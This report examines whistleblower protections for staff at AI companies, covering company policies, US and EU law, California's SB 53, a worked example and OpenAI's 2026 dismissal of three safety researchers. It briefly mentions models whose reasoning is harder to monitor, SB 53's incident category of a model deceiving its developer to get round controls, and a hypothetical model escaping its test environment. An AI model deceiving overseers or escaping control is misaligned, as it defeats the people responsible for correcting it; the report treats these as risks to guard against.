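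The vagueness about when a process has "failed" is a real defect, though a fixable one. In its appendix for the European Union, OpenAI lists circumstances in which the law may protect going to the media:

- The person reported the concern, and nobody took appropriate action within the legal time limit.
- The person reasonably believes that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest.
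- The person reasonably believes that going to the authorities would lead to retaliation or the destruction of evidence.

EU law requires OpenAI to accept these exceptions, which apply to possible breaches of EU law and so would not cover every lawful danger. Still, OpenAI's European staff know many of the same secrets as their American colleagues. If the company can operate while its staff in Dublin have a limited right to publish, a similar right would probably be workable in San Francisco.

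### The case against, and the replies

AI companies spend heavily on methods that a competitor could copy from a few pages. According to The Information, OpenAI, Anthropic and others have lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. The usual reply is that a warning seldom needs to reveal the method. A rival would learn almost nothing about how to build a model from the statement "The model failed this test and we released it anyway." Companies also define secrecy very broadly, as OpenAI did in its 2024 exit papers.

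The reply does not cover every case, because sometimes the danger is in the design itself. In 2026 The Information published an article about supposed new AI designs whose reasoning would be harder for people to monitor. Such a design would be both a safety problem and a valuable secret. Korbak and colleagues deny being the source and say that the article undermined their work to get companies to limit such designs.

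**Theft by rivals and foreign states.** OpenAI justifies its ban partly by citing its technology's "implications for U.S. national security". A foreign intelligence service could use a published account of weak security to find where to break in. This objection is strong while the weakness remains, but loses force once the company has had time to fix it. Security researchers already give software makers time to fix flaws before publishing them, often 90 days. If employees stay silent, a company under no pressure may leave open the kind of security hole that William Saunders described at OpenAI.

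The records of a biological-weapons test might show someone how to make a weapon. An insider can usually report the result and leave out the method, but might misjudge what is safe to publish. Suppose 200 people know a dangerous detail, and each has a 1% chance of wrongly deciding that the public should have it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes it is about 87%. Philosophers call this problem the unilateralist's curse, because when any member of a group can act alone, the most mistaken member may decide for everyone.

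The best answer to this is to set whom insiders tell first. An insider who has to consult an independent expert before publishing gets a second opinion from someone with no grievance against the company. It would make sense to require this step for technical material, except in emergencies. The letter's signatories propose something close to this rule, but with a wider exception that lets staff skip the step whenever the company has no adequate process.

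Leaks can make people inside a company less candid with each other. OpenAI calls open debate essential to its culture, and it includes leaks to the media in the misconduct it asks staff to report. People who expect to read their doubts in a newspaper will write fewer of them down, and managers who fear leaks will show the worst results to fewer colleagues. Safety work would suffer, and later insiders would find less evidence.

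Punishing disclosure can also silence people. Korbak and colleagues wrote that the way OpenAI handled their dismissals had left former colleagues afraid to speak and work as they had before, though they have an obvious interest in saying so. Nobody seems to have measured which fear silences people more, so this argument doesn't give either side much support.

All four objections give good reason to forbid publishing a model's code, a working attack or a laboratory method, which the public does not need in order to understand the danger, but little reason to punish someone who reveals that a company skipped a test or concealed an incident. Limiting the fourth principle to disclosures about what the company did and what its tests found would keep most of the benefit.

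### Which companies publish a policy

The companies have responded mainly by improving their internal channels. OpenAI published a three-page policy in October 2024, the first from a leading AI company, and replaced it with a 13-page version in January 2026. AIWI judged that the new version wholly or partly met 8 of its 13 recommendations.

AIWI launched a campaign in July 2025 for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. The Information reported that one company, which it did not name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter. Anthropic described its policy as non-public in the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), a survey of AI companies, but published part of it that December. The published part covers breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary rules on catastrophic risk. Separate policies, which were not public at the time, cover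 other misconduct.

Google has a public code of conduct that tells staff where to take concerns and bars retaliation, but no public whistleblowing policy. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies on evidence up to 3 June, found public policies only at OpenAI and Anthropic. No other company appears to have published one since. Meta has a policy that outsiders cannot read and is writing another on AI risks, while xAI and Mistral have described theirs without publishing them. The index found no policy for DeepSeek or Z.ai.

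The table compares the four companies with the most information available. Entries for Google and Meta rely heavily on what they told the institute.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Yes | Partial | No | No |
| Anonymous reports | Yes, with anonymous replies | Yes, with anonymous replies | No evidence of anonymous two-way contact | Yes, but no evidence of anonymous replies |
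| Access to the board | Compliance decides | No separate channel for complaints about executives | Separate channel for complaints about executives | No separate channel for complaints about executives |
| Contractors and former staff | Contractors everywhere, former staff in the EU | Broad, but exact scope unclear | Both | Both |
| Regular public figures on outcomes | No | No | No | No |

Two of the institute's scores for OpenAI look wrong. It gave the company 0 out of 10 for anonymous two-way contact, although OpenAI's policy describes this. Full marks would raise OpenAI's average from 5.4 to about 5.6, roughly level with Google and Anthropic. The institute also gave OpenAI 10 for a separate channel for complaints about executives, while AIWI found no such process in the policy. The policy's text supports AIWI, since it says only that compliance staff may refer a case to a board committee.

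At Anthropic, reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who in December 2025 was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder. Reports about that officer go to the company's president, Daniela Amodei, whose brother Dario is the chief executive. An employee with a complaint about the chief executive might reasonably want someone other than these two to read it. Anthropic (2026) describes three channels for safety concerns but calls only one of them anonymous, the one for breaches of its scaling policy.

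Google comes closest to the fourth principle. The institute gave it full marks for protecting responsible disclosure to the media when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent. OpenAI got 5 for its European appendix, and every other company got 0. However, Google's score rests on its survey answers, and outsiders can't easily hold the company to a promise they cannot read.

None of the nine companies scored a point for measuring how well its reporting system works, for example by counting reports, appeals and cases of retaliation. Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens publish annual whistleblowing statistics, so a company can release such figures and still keep individual cases confidential. Anthropic has promised to monitor its system and once gave METR some information about its use. Without regular figures, staff at an AI company cannot tell whether people who used the hotline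 got an answer or lost their jobs.

Even a generous policy may give employees little to rely on in court. AIWI points out that American technology companies generally employ people "at will", which lets them dismiss someone without giving a reason, and that a promise in a company policy does not usually override this. If a company breaks its promise not to retaliate, the employee will probably need a statute that forbids the retaliation.

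## What the law protects now

No single law protects everyone who reports AI danger. Insiders have to find one that fits among federal, state and European laws, most of which legislators wrote with other industries in mind. Five questions will test any of them:

1. Whom does it protect? Some laws cover only employees, while others include contractors and people who have left.
2. What may they report? Usually it has to be a breach of the law. A few laws also cover a serious danger that is legal.
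3. Whom may they tell? Most laws protect reports to a manager or an official, and very few protect a conversation with a journalist.
4. How sure must they be? The usual standard is reasonable belief, which protects a person who had good grounds for the report even if it proves wrong.
5. What happens if the employer retaliates? This includes what the employee can win and which side has to prove the reason for a dismissal.

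An insider needs a good answer to all five. Someone with excellent evidence who tells the wrong person may have no protection at all.

### Federal law for private employees

US law protects federal employees fairly broadly. Under the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, they may report a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" even if nobody has broken a law. Private employees have no general equivalent. Congress has passed separate laws for particular industries and kinds of wrongdoing, such as airline safety and fraud against shareholders. Sayidali and colleagues conclude that these laws generally don't cover warnings about AI safety.

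Some of these laws could still help in particular cases. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of publicly traded companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. A researcher at Google could use it if the company told investors that a system was safe while it had test results showing otherwise. The Act would not protect a researcher who reported only that the system was dangerous.

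Laws on federal contractors may be more useful, though they get little attention in the debate about AI. Congress has passed two similar laws, one for defence contracts and one for the contracts of most other agencies. They protect a contractor's employees who report what they reasonably believe is evidence of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The employees may report it to a manager responsible for investigating misconduct, an agency's inspector general or a member of Congress, among others. The San Francisco Public Press, a local news organisation, reported that the Department of Defense announced partnerships with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025, so these laws may cover all four companies. The laws do not expressly require the danger to be linked to the contract, but a court might decide that it must be. No AI case appears to have tested this.

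### The securities rule and the 2024 complaint

Since August 2011, Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 21F-17 has forbidden anyone to impede a person from telling the SEC about a possible securities violation. Enforcing an NDA to stop such a report, or threatening to, breaks the rule. The rule also applies to private companies. In September 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 because its exit agreements made departing staff give up any whistleblower award. These awards are 10–30% of the money the SEC collects in a large case, so a person who has signed them away has much less reason to risk reporting.

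In July 2024 insiders used the rule against OpenAI. Their complaint to the SEC, which The Washington Post reported on 13 July, alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to give up these awards and to get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. It also alleged that the non-disparagement clauses had no exception for reports to the SEC. OpenAI said that its whistleblower policy protected the right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit paperwork.

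The allegation about awards looks the strongest of the three. OpenAI's General Release required departing staff to give up these awards, and the SEC had fined Monolith for a similar term less than a year before. The other two allegations fit the release less well, because it let people give information to any state or federal agency. They may concern other contracts or earlier versions of the release. The SEC does not appear to have announced any penalty against OpenAI.

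Even a successful complaint would have had limited value for AI safety. The rule protects reports about securities violations, and a dangerous model does not involve one unless the company has misled its investors. Federal securities law also has two protections against dismissal. Sarbanes-Oxley covers a report to a manager, but only at a publicly traded company. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 also covers private companies, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that it protects only people who have reported to the SEC itself.

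### Labour and trade-secret law

Two other federal laws can weaken an NDA, though neither is a whistleblower law in the usual sense. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gives most private employees the right to act together over their working conditions. In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), the National Labor Relations Board decided that an employer could break the law merely by offering staff a severance agreement with broad secrecy and non-disparagement terms. By that standard, much of OpenAI's 2024 release agreement would have been doubtful. But the act excludes contractors and supervisors, and many senior researchers are supervisors. The board also tends to reverse itself when a new president appoints its members. And because the act covers only working conditions, it might protect engineers who jointly complain that they have too little time for safety tests, but it probably would not protect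 them for disclosing that a model can help to build a weapon.

Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, in force since 11 May 2016, anyone, including a contractor, can disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer without liability under trade-secret law, if the only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. This immunity is especially useful early on, because an insider who is unsure whether something is illegal can show the evidence to a lawyer and ask. But it does not stop the employer from dismissing the insider, and it does not cover disclosing a danger that the insider knows is legal.

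### California's general whistleblower law

Most leading US AI companies are headquartered in California, where section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects employees in every industry who report suspected violations of a law or regulation. Under Counsel Stack's *California § 1102.5*, employees must have "reasonable cause to believe" that a violation has occurred. They may report it to a government or law enforcement agency, a person with authority over them, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The current version of the section took effect on 1 January 2024.

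The law sets a low burden of proof for employees. Writing for the California Supreme Court in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.*, Kruger (2022) confirmed that an employee has to show only that retaliation was probably a contributing factor in the dismissal, even if there were others. The employer then has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard, that it would have dismissed the person anyway. An employee who wins can receive a penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation, on top of other remedies, according to Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024).

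The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that section 1102.5 leaves out contractors, whom AI companies often use to attack their models in tests. The section also covers only reports of legal violations, so it does not protect an employee who reports a danger that breaks no law.

A less obvious problem is that the section, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*, does not apply to company rules that protect trade secrets, or to action against employees who break them. An AI company can argue that almost any unpublished test result is a trade secret. Courts might reject that argument when the employee has told only a regulator, but an employee can't be sure of this in advance.

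### What SB 53 adds

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). It applies to "frontier developers", which train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and has stricter rules for "large" ones with revenue above $500 million a year. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI could publicly identify only OpenAI and xAI as frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. The list is almost certainly longer now, because the leading companies have trained several generations of models since then.

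SB 53 helps ordinary employees mainly by making more conduct illegal. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Frontier developers may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and they must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

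Any employee who reasonably believes the company has broken these rules can report it under section 1102.5. Before 2026, a company that skipped a check required by its own safety policy might not have broken any law. Now a large developer that skips a check required by its published framework violates SB 53. For most staff this is probably the most valuable part of the law, although debate has focused on its other protections.

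**Who may report a lawful danger.** SB 53 also lets some staff report a danger when nobody has broken a law. It calls them "covered employees", meaning those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Critical safety incidents include:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) that leads to injury or loss of property
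- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Safety researchers, such as the three whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, probably meet the definition. A security engineer who protects the weights might also meet it. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the definition probably covers most employees whose work relates to AI safety, but a court could limit it to a small team. An engineer who works on a chatbot's shopping features and happens to see an alarming result probably falls outside it.

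Covered employees may report a "specific and substantial danger" to people's health or safety if it comes from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

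The threshold concerns how bad the harm could be, not how bad it will probably be. A model with a 2% chance of causing an accident that seriously injures 5,000 people has an expected toll of 100, and it might qualify if a court accepts that a 2% risk is "material". A model that is almost certain to injure 40 people cannot qualify, because 40 injuries fall below the threshold. The harm must also come from a single incident, so a model that injured ten people in each of a hundred separate accidents would not meet the threshold.

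The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes some large risks. It does not cover a cyberattack that a person directs a model to carry out, however much damage the attack does. It also does not cover harm from lawful activity of the federal government, which may matter as the military adopts AI. A fall in a company's share price does not count towards the $1 billion.

Under SB 53, a covered employee can report a catastrophic risk before anyone is injured, because such a risk is by definition something that has not happened yet. The San Francisco Public Press misread the statute when it reported that the law usually protects people only after somebody has been hurt. Three of the four types of critical safety incident do require actual harm, but the list of incidents defines which employees the law covers, not what they may report.

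Under SB 53, covered employees may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. "The Attorney General" must mean California's, because SB 53 requires the same official to report to the state legislature each year. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, was unsure whether the term meant the state or the federal official. It is less clear whether a member of Congress is a "federal authority". Journalists and third-party evaluators are not on the list.

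The law keeps employees' reports largely confidential, and as a result little of the evidence reaches the public. Covered employees can use the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline, whose staff must keep the caller's identity confidential during the initial review, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The public cannot obtain employees' reports through a records request. The Attorney General may pass a report to lawmakers, the governor or other agencies, but the law guarantees the public only an anonymised annual summary, starting on 1 January 2027.

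### The internal channel and the remedies

Large developers must also give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee who made the report every month, and share reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, though not with any officer or director the report accuses. OpenAI's compliance team normally decides whether a safety concern reaches the board, so this channel could let covered employees reach the board without that team's approval. However, directors may not hear of an urgent problem for up to three months.

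Employees may use the channel if they believe "in good faith" that there is a danger, but SB 53 protects them from retaliation only if they had "reasonable cause" for the belief. An honest employee with weak evidence could therefore use the channel as the law intends and have no claim if the company identified them and retaliated. The Institute for Law & AI adds that nothing expressly stops a company from trying to identify who made a report.

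SB 53 has the same strong rule on proof as section 1102.5. An employee can also ask a court for a quick temporary order against retaliation, and the judge must consider whether refusing it would frighten other staff. An appeal does not suspend the order. For a dismissed researcher, such an order could matter more than money, because the safety problem would be long out of date by the end of a two-year lawsuit.

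The law is unclear on damages. Luskin notes that SB 53 provides for attorney's fees but, unlike Sarbanes-Oxley, does not mention back pay or compensation. The Institute for Law & AI thinks that a whistleblower could still win damages. It is more concerned about the $10,000 penalty, which is at most one fifty-thousandth of a large developer's revenue. SB 53 also leaves arbitration agreements in place, so a company may be able to move much of a dispute out of public view. A pending federal bill would void such agreements for AI whistleblowers.

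### The late amendments and the sponsors' answer

The bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, had first tried to regulate advanced AI with SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. In April 2025, the Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a comment on the group's draft, suggested protecting anyone who reasonably believed there was a "substantial and specific danger", as federal law does for government staff. The group's final report in June favoured broad protection, and early drafts of SB 53 covered any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer.

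Amendments of 29 August and 5 September 2025, shortly before the final votes, removed most of that breadth. Contractors lost protection, and only employees with safety duties kept it for reporting dangers that break no law. Ganz and Koch write in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that third-party evaluators also lost protection at the last minute, so an NDA can prevent an evaluator from taking a serious finding to a regulator. Lawmakers did broaden protection in one way after July, by lowering the threshold, which had been more than 100 deaths according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

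Some early supporters were dismayed. The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers in the technology industry, told the San Francisco Public Press that the narrower definition threatened transparency. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, said that staff would need "a crystal ball" to show that a problem would do enough damage. Rosenberg overstates the difficulty, because the statute requires reasonable cause, not proof. But a frightened employee may interpret the threshold as Rosenberg does and keep quiet.

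Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of the three groups that sponsored the bill, defended the compromise, saying that if too many people had these protections, many more might use them unfairly against companies. The sponsors wanted to protect the public but also took seriously the companies' fears for their trade secrets and reputations. Wiener called the bill balanced and said it was the first law Wiener knew of to protect reports about a safety practice that might be legal.

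SB 53 protects reports only to colleagues and government officials, so covering contractors would not have given anyone a new right to publish a secret. This weakens the trade-secret argument against covering them. Gandhi's concern about unfair use is stronger. Contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry, and some people might make a weak report to protect themselves from a deserved dismissal. Employers would then have to meet the high standard of proof in more cases. This might justify excluding contractors whose work has nothing to do with safety, but hardly those hired to find dangers in a company's models.

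New York has protected reports of lawful dangers since 2022, and federal laws did so for some industries earlier, so Wiener's claim to be first is wrong. A better defence of the narrow law is that it may have been the only one Newsom would sign, since he had vetoed the broader bill a year before. Wiener's communications director told the San Francisco Public Press that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics took part in the discussions. The senator's office would not say who had asked for which change, so it is hard to judge how much each side insisted on.

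### New York's broader law

Staff in New York get their whistleblower protection from section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which has applied in its current form since 26 January 2022. The state's own AI law, the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, added no new whistleblower rules. The full text of section 740 is in the New York State Department of Labor's *Notice of Employee Rights, Protections, and Obligations Under Labor Law Section 740*.

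It protects current employees, former employees and individual contractors in any industry. They may report a violation of the law or anything they reasonably believe poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". There is no minimum number of victims. They may tell a supervisor or a public body, which includes any court, law enforcement agency, legislature or individual legislator. They may also refuse to take part in the dangerous activity, a right that SB 53 does not expressly give.

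Before going to a public body, the employee normally has to tell a supervisor and give the company a reasonable chance to fix the problem. The employee can skip this step if the danger is imminent and serious, if telling the supervisor would probably lead someone to destroy evidence, or if the supervisor already knows and will not act. OpenAI executives rejected security warnings from two employees before the 2026 break-in. If those employees had worked in New York, they could probably have relied on the last exception.

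An employee who wins can get the job back, lost pay, a penalty of up to $10,000 from the employer and, for wilful retaliation, punitive damages. The rules on proof are less favourable to employees than California's, because the employer has a defence if it acted for another reason and the section does not require clear and convincing evidence of that. A court can make an employee pay the company's legal fees if the claim had no basis. Someone worried about a danger that breaks no law is still clearly better protected in New York than in California.

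### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive sets general rules that member states had to write into national law by 17 December 2021. Since 2 August 2026, the directive has also covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The EU AI Office, which supervises the most capable general-purpose models, opened a reporting channel in November 2025, before that protection applied.

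The directive covers more people than any of the American laws discussed here. It protects employees, former staff, job applicants, contractors and people who work for a contractor or supplier. An evaluator's staff may therefore be able to report what they find at an AI company. Whistleblowers need reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. They can report inside the company or go straight to an authority, and in limited circumstances they can go public, as OpenAI's European policy acknowledges. If an employer punishes someone after a report, the law presumes retaliation and the employer has to justify its action. A person who follows the rules is not liable for revealing a trade secret if doing so was necessary to expose the breach.

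The directive's main limit is that it covers breaches of EU law, including those that are suspected or very likely to happen, but not every danger. Under the AI Act, companies that offer the most capable models in Europe have had to assess and reduce "systemic" risks since 2 August 2025. But the act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, when insiders may see the first signs of danger.

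Member states can add protections. Ireland, where several American AI companies have offices, also protects workers who report a danger to someone's health or safety. An engineer in San Francisco can send a report to the AI Office but probably could not use EU law to challenge a dismissal under a Californian contract.

### A worked example

Suppose an engineer at a large AI company finds that a model may be able to escape its test environment. The engineer thinks the most likely serious result of an escape would be a hospital cyberattack that injured about ten patients, and has no reason to expect a much worse outcome. No law has been broken. The engineer's job is to manage this kind of risk, so the engineer is a covered employee under SB 53.

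The table shows whether the engineer would have legal protection against retaliation. The second California column differs from the first only in that it assumes the company had promised adequate containment in the framework it published under SB 53. The last column gives the EU's minimum rules, with a regulator in place of the state attorney general.

| The engineer tells | California | California, if the flaw breaks the published framework | New York | EU minimum |
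|---|---|---|---|---|
| A manager | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| A state attorney general | No | Yes | Yes, normally after telling a manager | No |
| A third-party evaluator | No | No | No | No |
| A journalist | No | No | No | No |

In California the engineer passes the first question but fails the second. Ten injuries are too few for SB 53, and section 1102.5 does not apply because nobody has broken a law. Neither law protects the engineer even for telling a manager. The engineer needs that protection in case the manager reacts badly, though most managers would welcome the warning. If the company has a federal contract, the law on contractors might protect the engineer.

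The promise in the framework matters because breaking it is illegal. The engineer needs only reasonable cause to believe the company broke it, even if that belief turns out to be wrong. For an engineer in California, it therefore helps to read the company's framework before reporting anything, and to say in the report which commitment seems to be broken. The worst realistic case also matters. If the model could plausibly attack many hospitals at once, the engineer may have reasonable cause to report a catastrophic risk, even though a smaller accident is more likely.

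In New York, a danger to ten patients is enough, because it is specific and people could be seriously hurt. Protection would be less certain if the model threatened only a company's data, since the section covers danger to public health or safety, not financial loss. The engineer could also refuse to run the test.

In this example, none of these laws protects the engineer for telling a third-party evaluator or a journalist. The evaluator may be the person best able to judge whether the containment is weak, but the engineer would risk dismissal and a lawsuit for breaking an NDA. The engineer could ask a general technical question without revealing anything confidential, for example through AIWI's Third Opinion service. The engineer could also criticise the company to a journalist in general terms if no non-disparagement clause applied, but these laws would not protect them from being dismissed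 for it.

Even where the answer in the table is yes, the official who receives the report may not be able to do much with it. The Institute for Law & AI points out that California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger involves no violation of law. Ganz and Koch cite a survey of staff at leading AI companies in which every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. The survey came from AIWI, a whistleblowing group that Koch founded, and people who answer such a group's questions may be more worried than their colleagues. California's Attorney General has since announced plans to hire an AI expert.

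## Judging a dismissal: retaliation or breach of confidentiality

Most of these laws protect an employee only against retaliation, so a dispute over a dismissal usually depends on why the employer dismissed the employee. On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information, and the three replied that they had followed the rules as they understood them. Both accounts fit almost everything made public, so outsiders have to rely on indirect signs.

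Whether the employee broke a rule and whether the company dismissed them for breaking it are separate questions. If the company ignores the same breach by other people, the dismissal may be retaliation even though the employee did break the rule. Under California law, an employee has to show only that retaliation contributed to the decision, not that it was the only reason.

### Five signs

1. **Timing.** A dismissal soon after a safety report is suspicious, but less so if the company discovered a breach in between.
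2. **Consistency of the stated reason.** An employer that tells the employee one thing and the press or a court another may be using a pretext, which is a false reason given to hide the real one.
3. **Treatment of others.** If colleagues did the same thing and kept their jobs, the rule cannot be the whole explanation.
4. **Whether the contact was part of the job.** A company can hardly object that an employee talked to people it had assigned them to talk to, though it can object to what they said.
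5. **What the company will document.** An employer with a good case can usually point to a written rule, a date and a breach.

A sign is useful only if it is more likely under one explanation than the other. Suppose a reader starts with even odds and learns that the company will not give details. If 90% of retaliating employers would refuse, but so would 80% of honest ones, the chance of retaliation rises only from 50% to 53%. The reader then learns that several colleagues did the same thing without being punished, which is three times as likely if the employer is retaliating. The chance rises to about 77%. These numbers are invented, but a company's silence will often matter much less than a good comparison with colleagues.

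### What OpenAI says

In its first statement, OpenAI said the three researchers had acted "outside established company procedures" and broken "the trust essential to our work", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). OpenAI also said it had found a pattern of misconduct. On 9 October it added that a "thorough investigation" had found breaches of "clear policies", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). In the same statement, also reported in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

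OpenAI has said little about how it investigated, but The Wall Street Journal published an account later in October, which Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) summarises. The inquiry reportedly began after The Information published its 1 September article about hard-to-monitor designs, which concerned Astra, a new OpenAI model. OpenAI suspected a leak. That month its security team called the three researchers into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

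The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, who then worked at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. On some of their phones it found chats with Greenblatt in which someone had set messages to disappear after a chosen time.

### What the researchers say

Korbak and two colleagues published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies on 8 October. They wrote that they had acted "within the working norms of the time", and each also described on X what OpenAI had told them.

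Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR, the evaluator the company had asked to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He wrote that OpenAI told him, verbally but not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

Balesni had also worked on the Hugging Face investigation. He was trying to get AI companies to commit jointly to keeping their models' reasoning open to monitoring, and he says OpenAI's executives and board were involved in this work. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations".

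Wang, who helped run OpenAI's work on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe), says the company gave her a quite different reason, that she had accessed an executive's e-mail. She says OpenAI had given her access to the account for recruiting, and that the IT department never removed it, though she asked it to when she no longer needed the access. Koch and two co-authors add that Wang said she had opened the e-mail by accident and reported it within minutes.

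### How the signs apply

The timing fits both retaliation and a breach of confidentiality. OpenAI had an obvious reason to look for a leaker in September, because a journalist had just published what seemed to be details of an unreleased design. But Korbak had been studying why people found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor, and all three had argued for years that companies should keep such reasoning visible. This made them natural suspects for a leak about Astra, as well as likely targets for an executive who was tired of hearing about the subject.

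Koch and the co-authors also find it significant that two days before the dismissals, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord that committed companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. The timing makes the dismissals look hypocritical, but it is weak evidence of motive, because a company that wanted to punish contact with evaluators would have had good reason to wait a few weeks.

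OpenAI's public reason hardly changed between 1 and 9 October, which counts slightly in its favour. The reasons it reportedly gave in private are harder to reconcile. Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, repeated the Journal's first report that the three had allegedly shared secrets with an outside safety organisation. That allegation could describe the complaints against Korbak and Balesni, but it has nothing to do with an executive's e-mail.

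"Mishandled sensitive information" is broad enough to cover all three complaints, as well as a breach in which no secret left the company, such as reading the wrong e-mail or discussing work in self-deleting messages. OpenAI's statement could therefore be true even if the researchers are right that they never shared confidential information with outsiders. Many readers probably took the statement to mean that the researchers had leaked something, but OpenAI did not quite say that publicly.

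Korbak's strongest point is that contact with METR was part of his job. OpenAI had invited METR in and made him METR's contact, so the contact itself cannot have been the offence, though what he sent or how he sent it could have been. An investigator needs unpublished information, and a contact who wants to help might share more than the company had agreed to.

This defence does not obviously extend to Greenblatt, who worked for a different organisation. Balesni's work with other companies falls between the two. If executives had approved the project, they must have expected him to discuss it with outsiders, but they may not have left it to him to decide which details were sensitive. Wang says she read the e-mail by accident, and does not claim that reading it was part of her job. The company's computer records should show whether it was an accident.

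The disappearing messages are weak evidence that the three leaked secrets. Someone passing on secrets would probably use them, but so do many people who value privacy, including researchers who worry about hackers. The setting also deletes messages that could have cleared an innocent person. If OpenAI had a written rule against discussing work in such messages, and the three knew of it, the chats would be a breach whatever they contained.

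Very little is known about how OpenAI treated others who did the same things. The three say their conduct was normal, and their former colleagues could confirm or deny this. In OpenAI's favour, the company does not seem to dismiss people simply for speaking up about risk. According to the letter, 394 of its employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 petition asking the US government to support ways of deliberately slowing AI development, and OpenAI plainly has not dismissed hundreds of people for it. But one signature among hundreds troubles executives much less than a researcher who talks to outside investigators every week.

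OpenAI has publicly documented almost nothing. Forlini wrote on 9 October that the company had not disclosed specific reasons, and OpenAI's statement that day mentions "clear policies" without naming one. An honest employer might well be just as quiet, whether to protect the privacy of former staff, because lawyers usually advise against public accusations, or because describing a leak in detail can repeat it. None of these reasons would prevent OpenAI from telling each researcher in writing which rule they had broken. If Korbak's account is accurate, the company did not do this when it dismissed him, and that is more suspicious than its silence towards the press.

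The evidence suggests that OpenAI probably believed the three had broken its rules. It had an apparent leak to investigate, and it seems to have looked at their phones before it dismissed them. It is much less clear that OpenAI would have dismissed less outspoken employees for the same conduct. If all Wang did was open one e-mail by accident, a warning would have been the more usual response.

### What lawmakers asked

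On 29 October, 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Sam Altman about the dismissals. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they called the three "apparent whistleblowers". They asked Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information, and set out 11 groups of questions for OpenAI to answer by 13 November. The questions included what the three had shared and with whom, why that justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups.

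These are good questions, and the one about other staff could produce the missing comparison. But the letter is based mostly on press reports and statements from the two sides, so it is not independent evidence of retaliation.

The term "whistleblower" also doesn't fit the three well. They deny leaking anything, and neither side has described any of them formally reporting a danger. If OpenAI did punish them for something other than a breach, it was probably for arguing inside the company and working closely with outsiders. The law protects such conduct less reliably than it protects a report to an official.

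### Leopold Aschenbrenner, 2024

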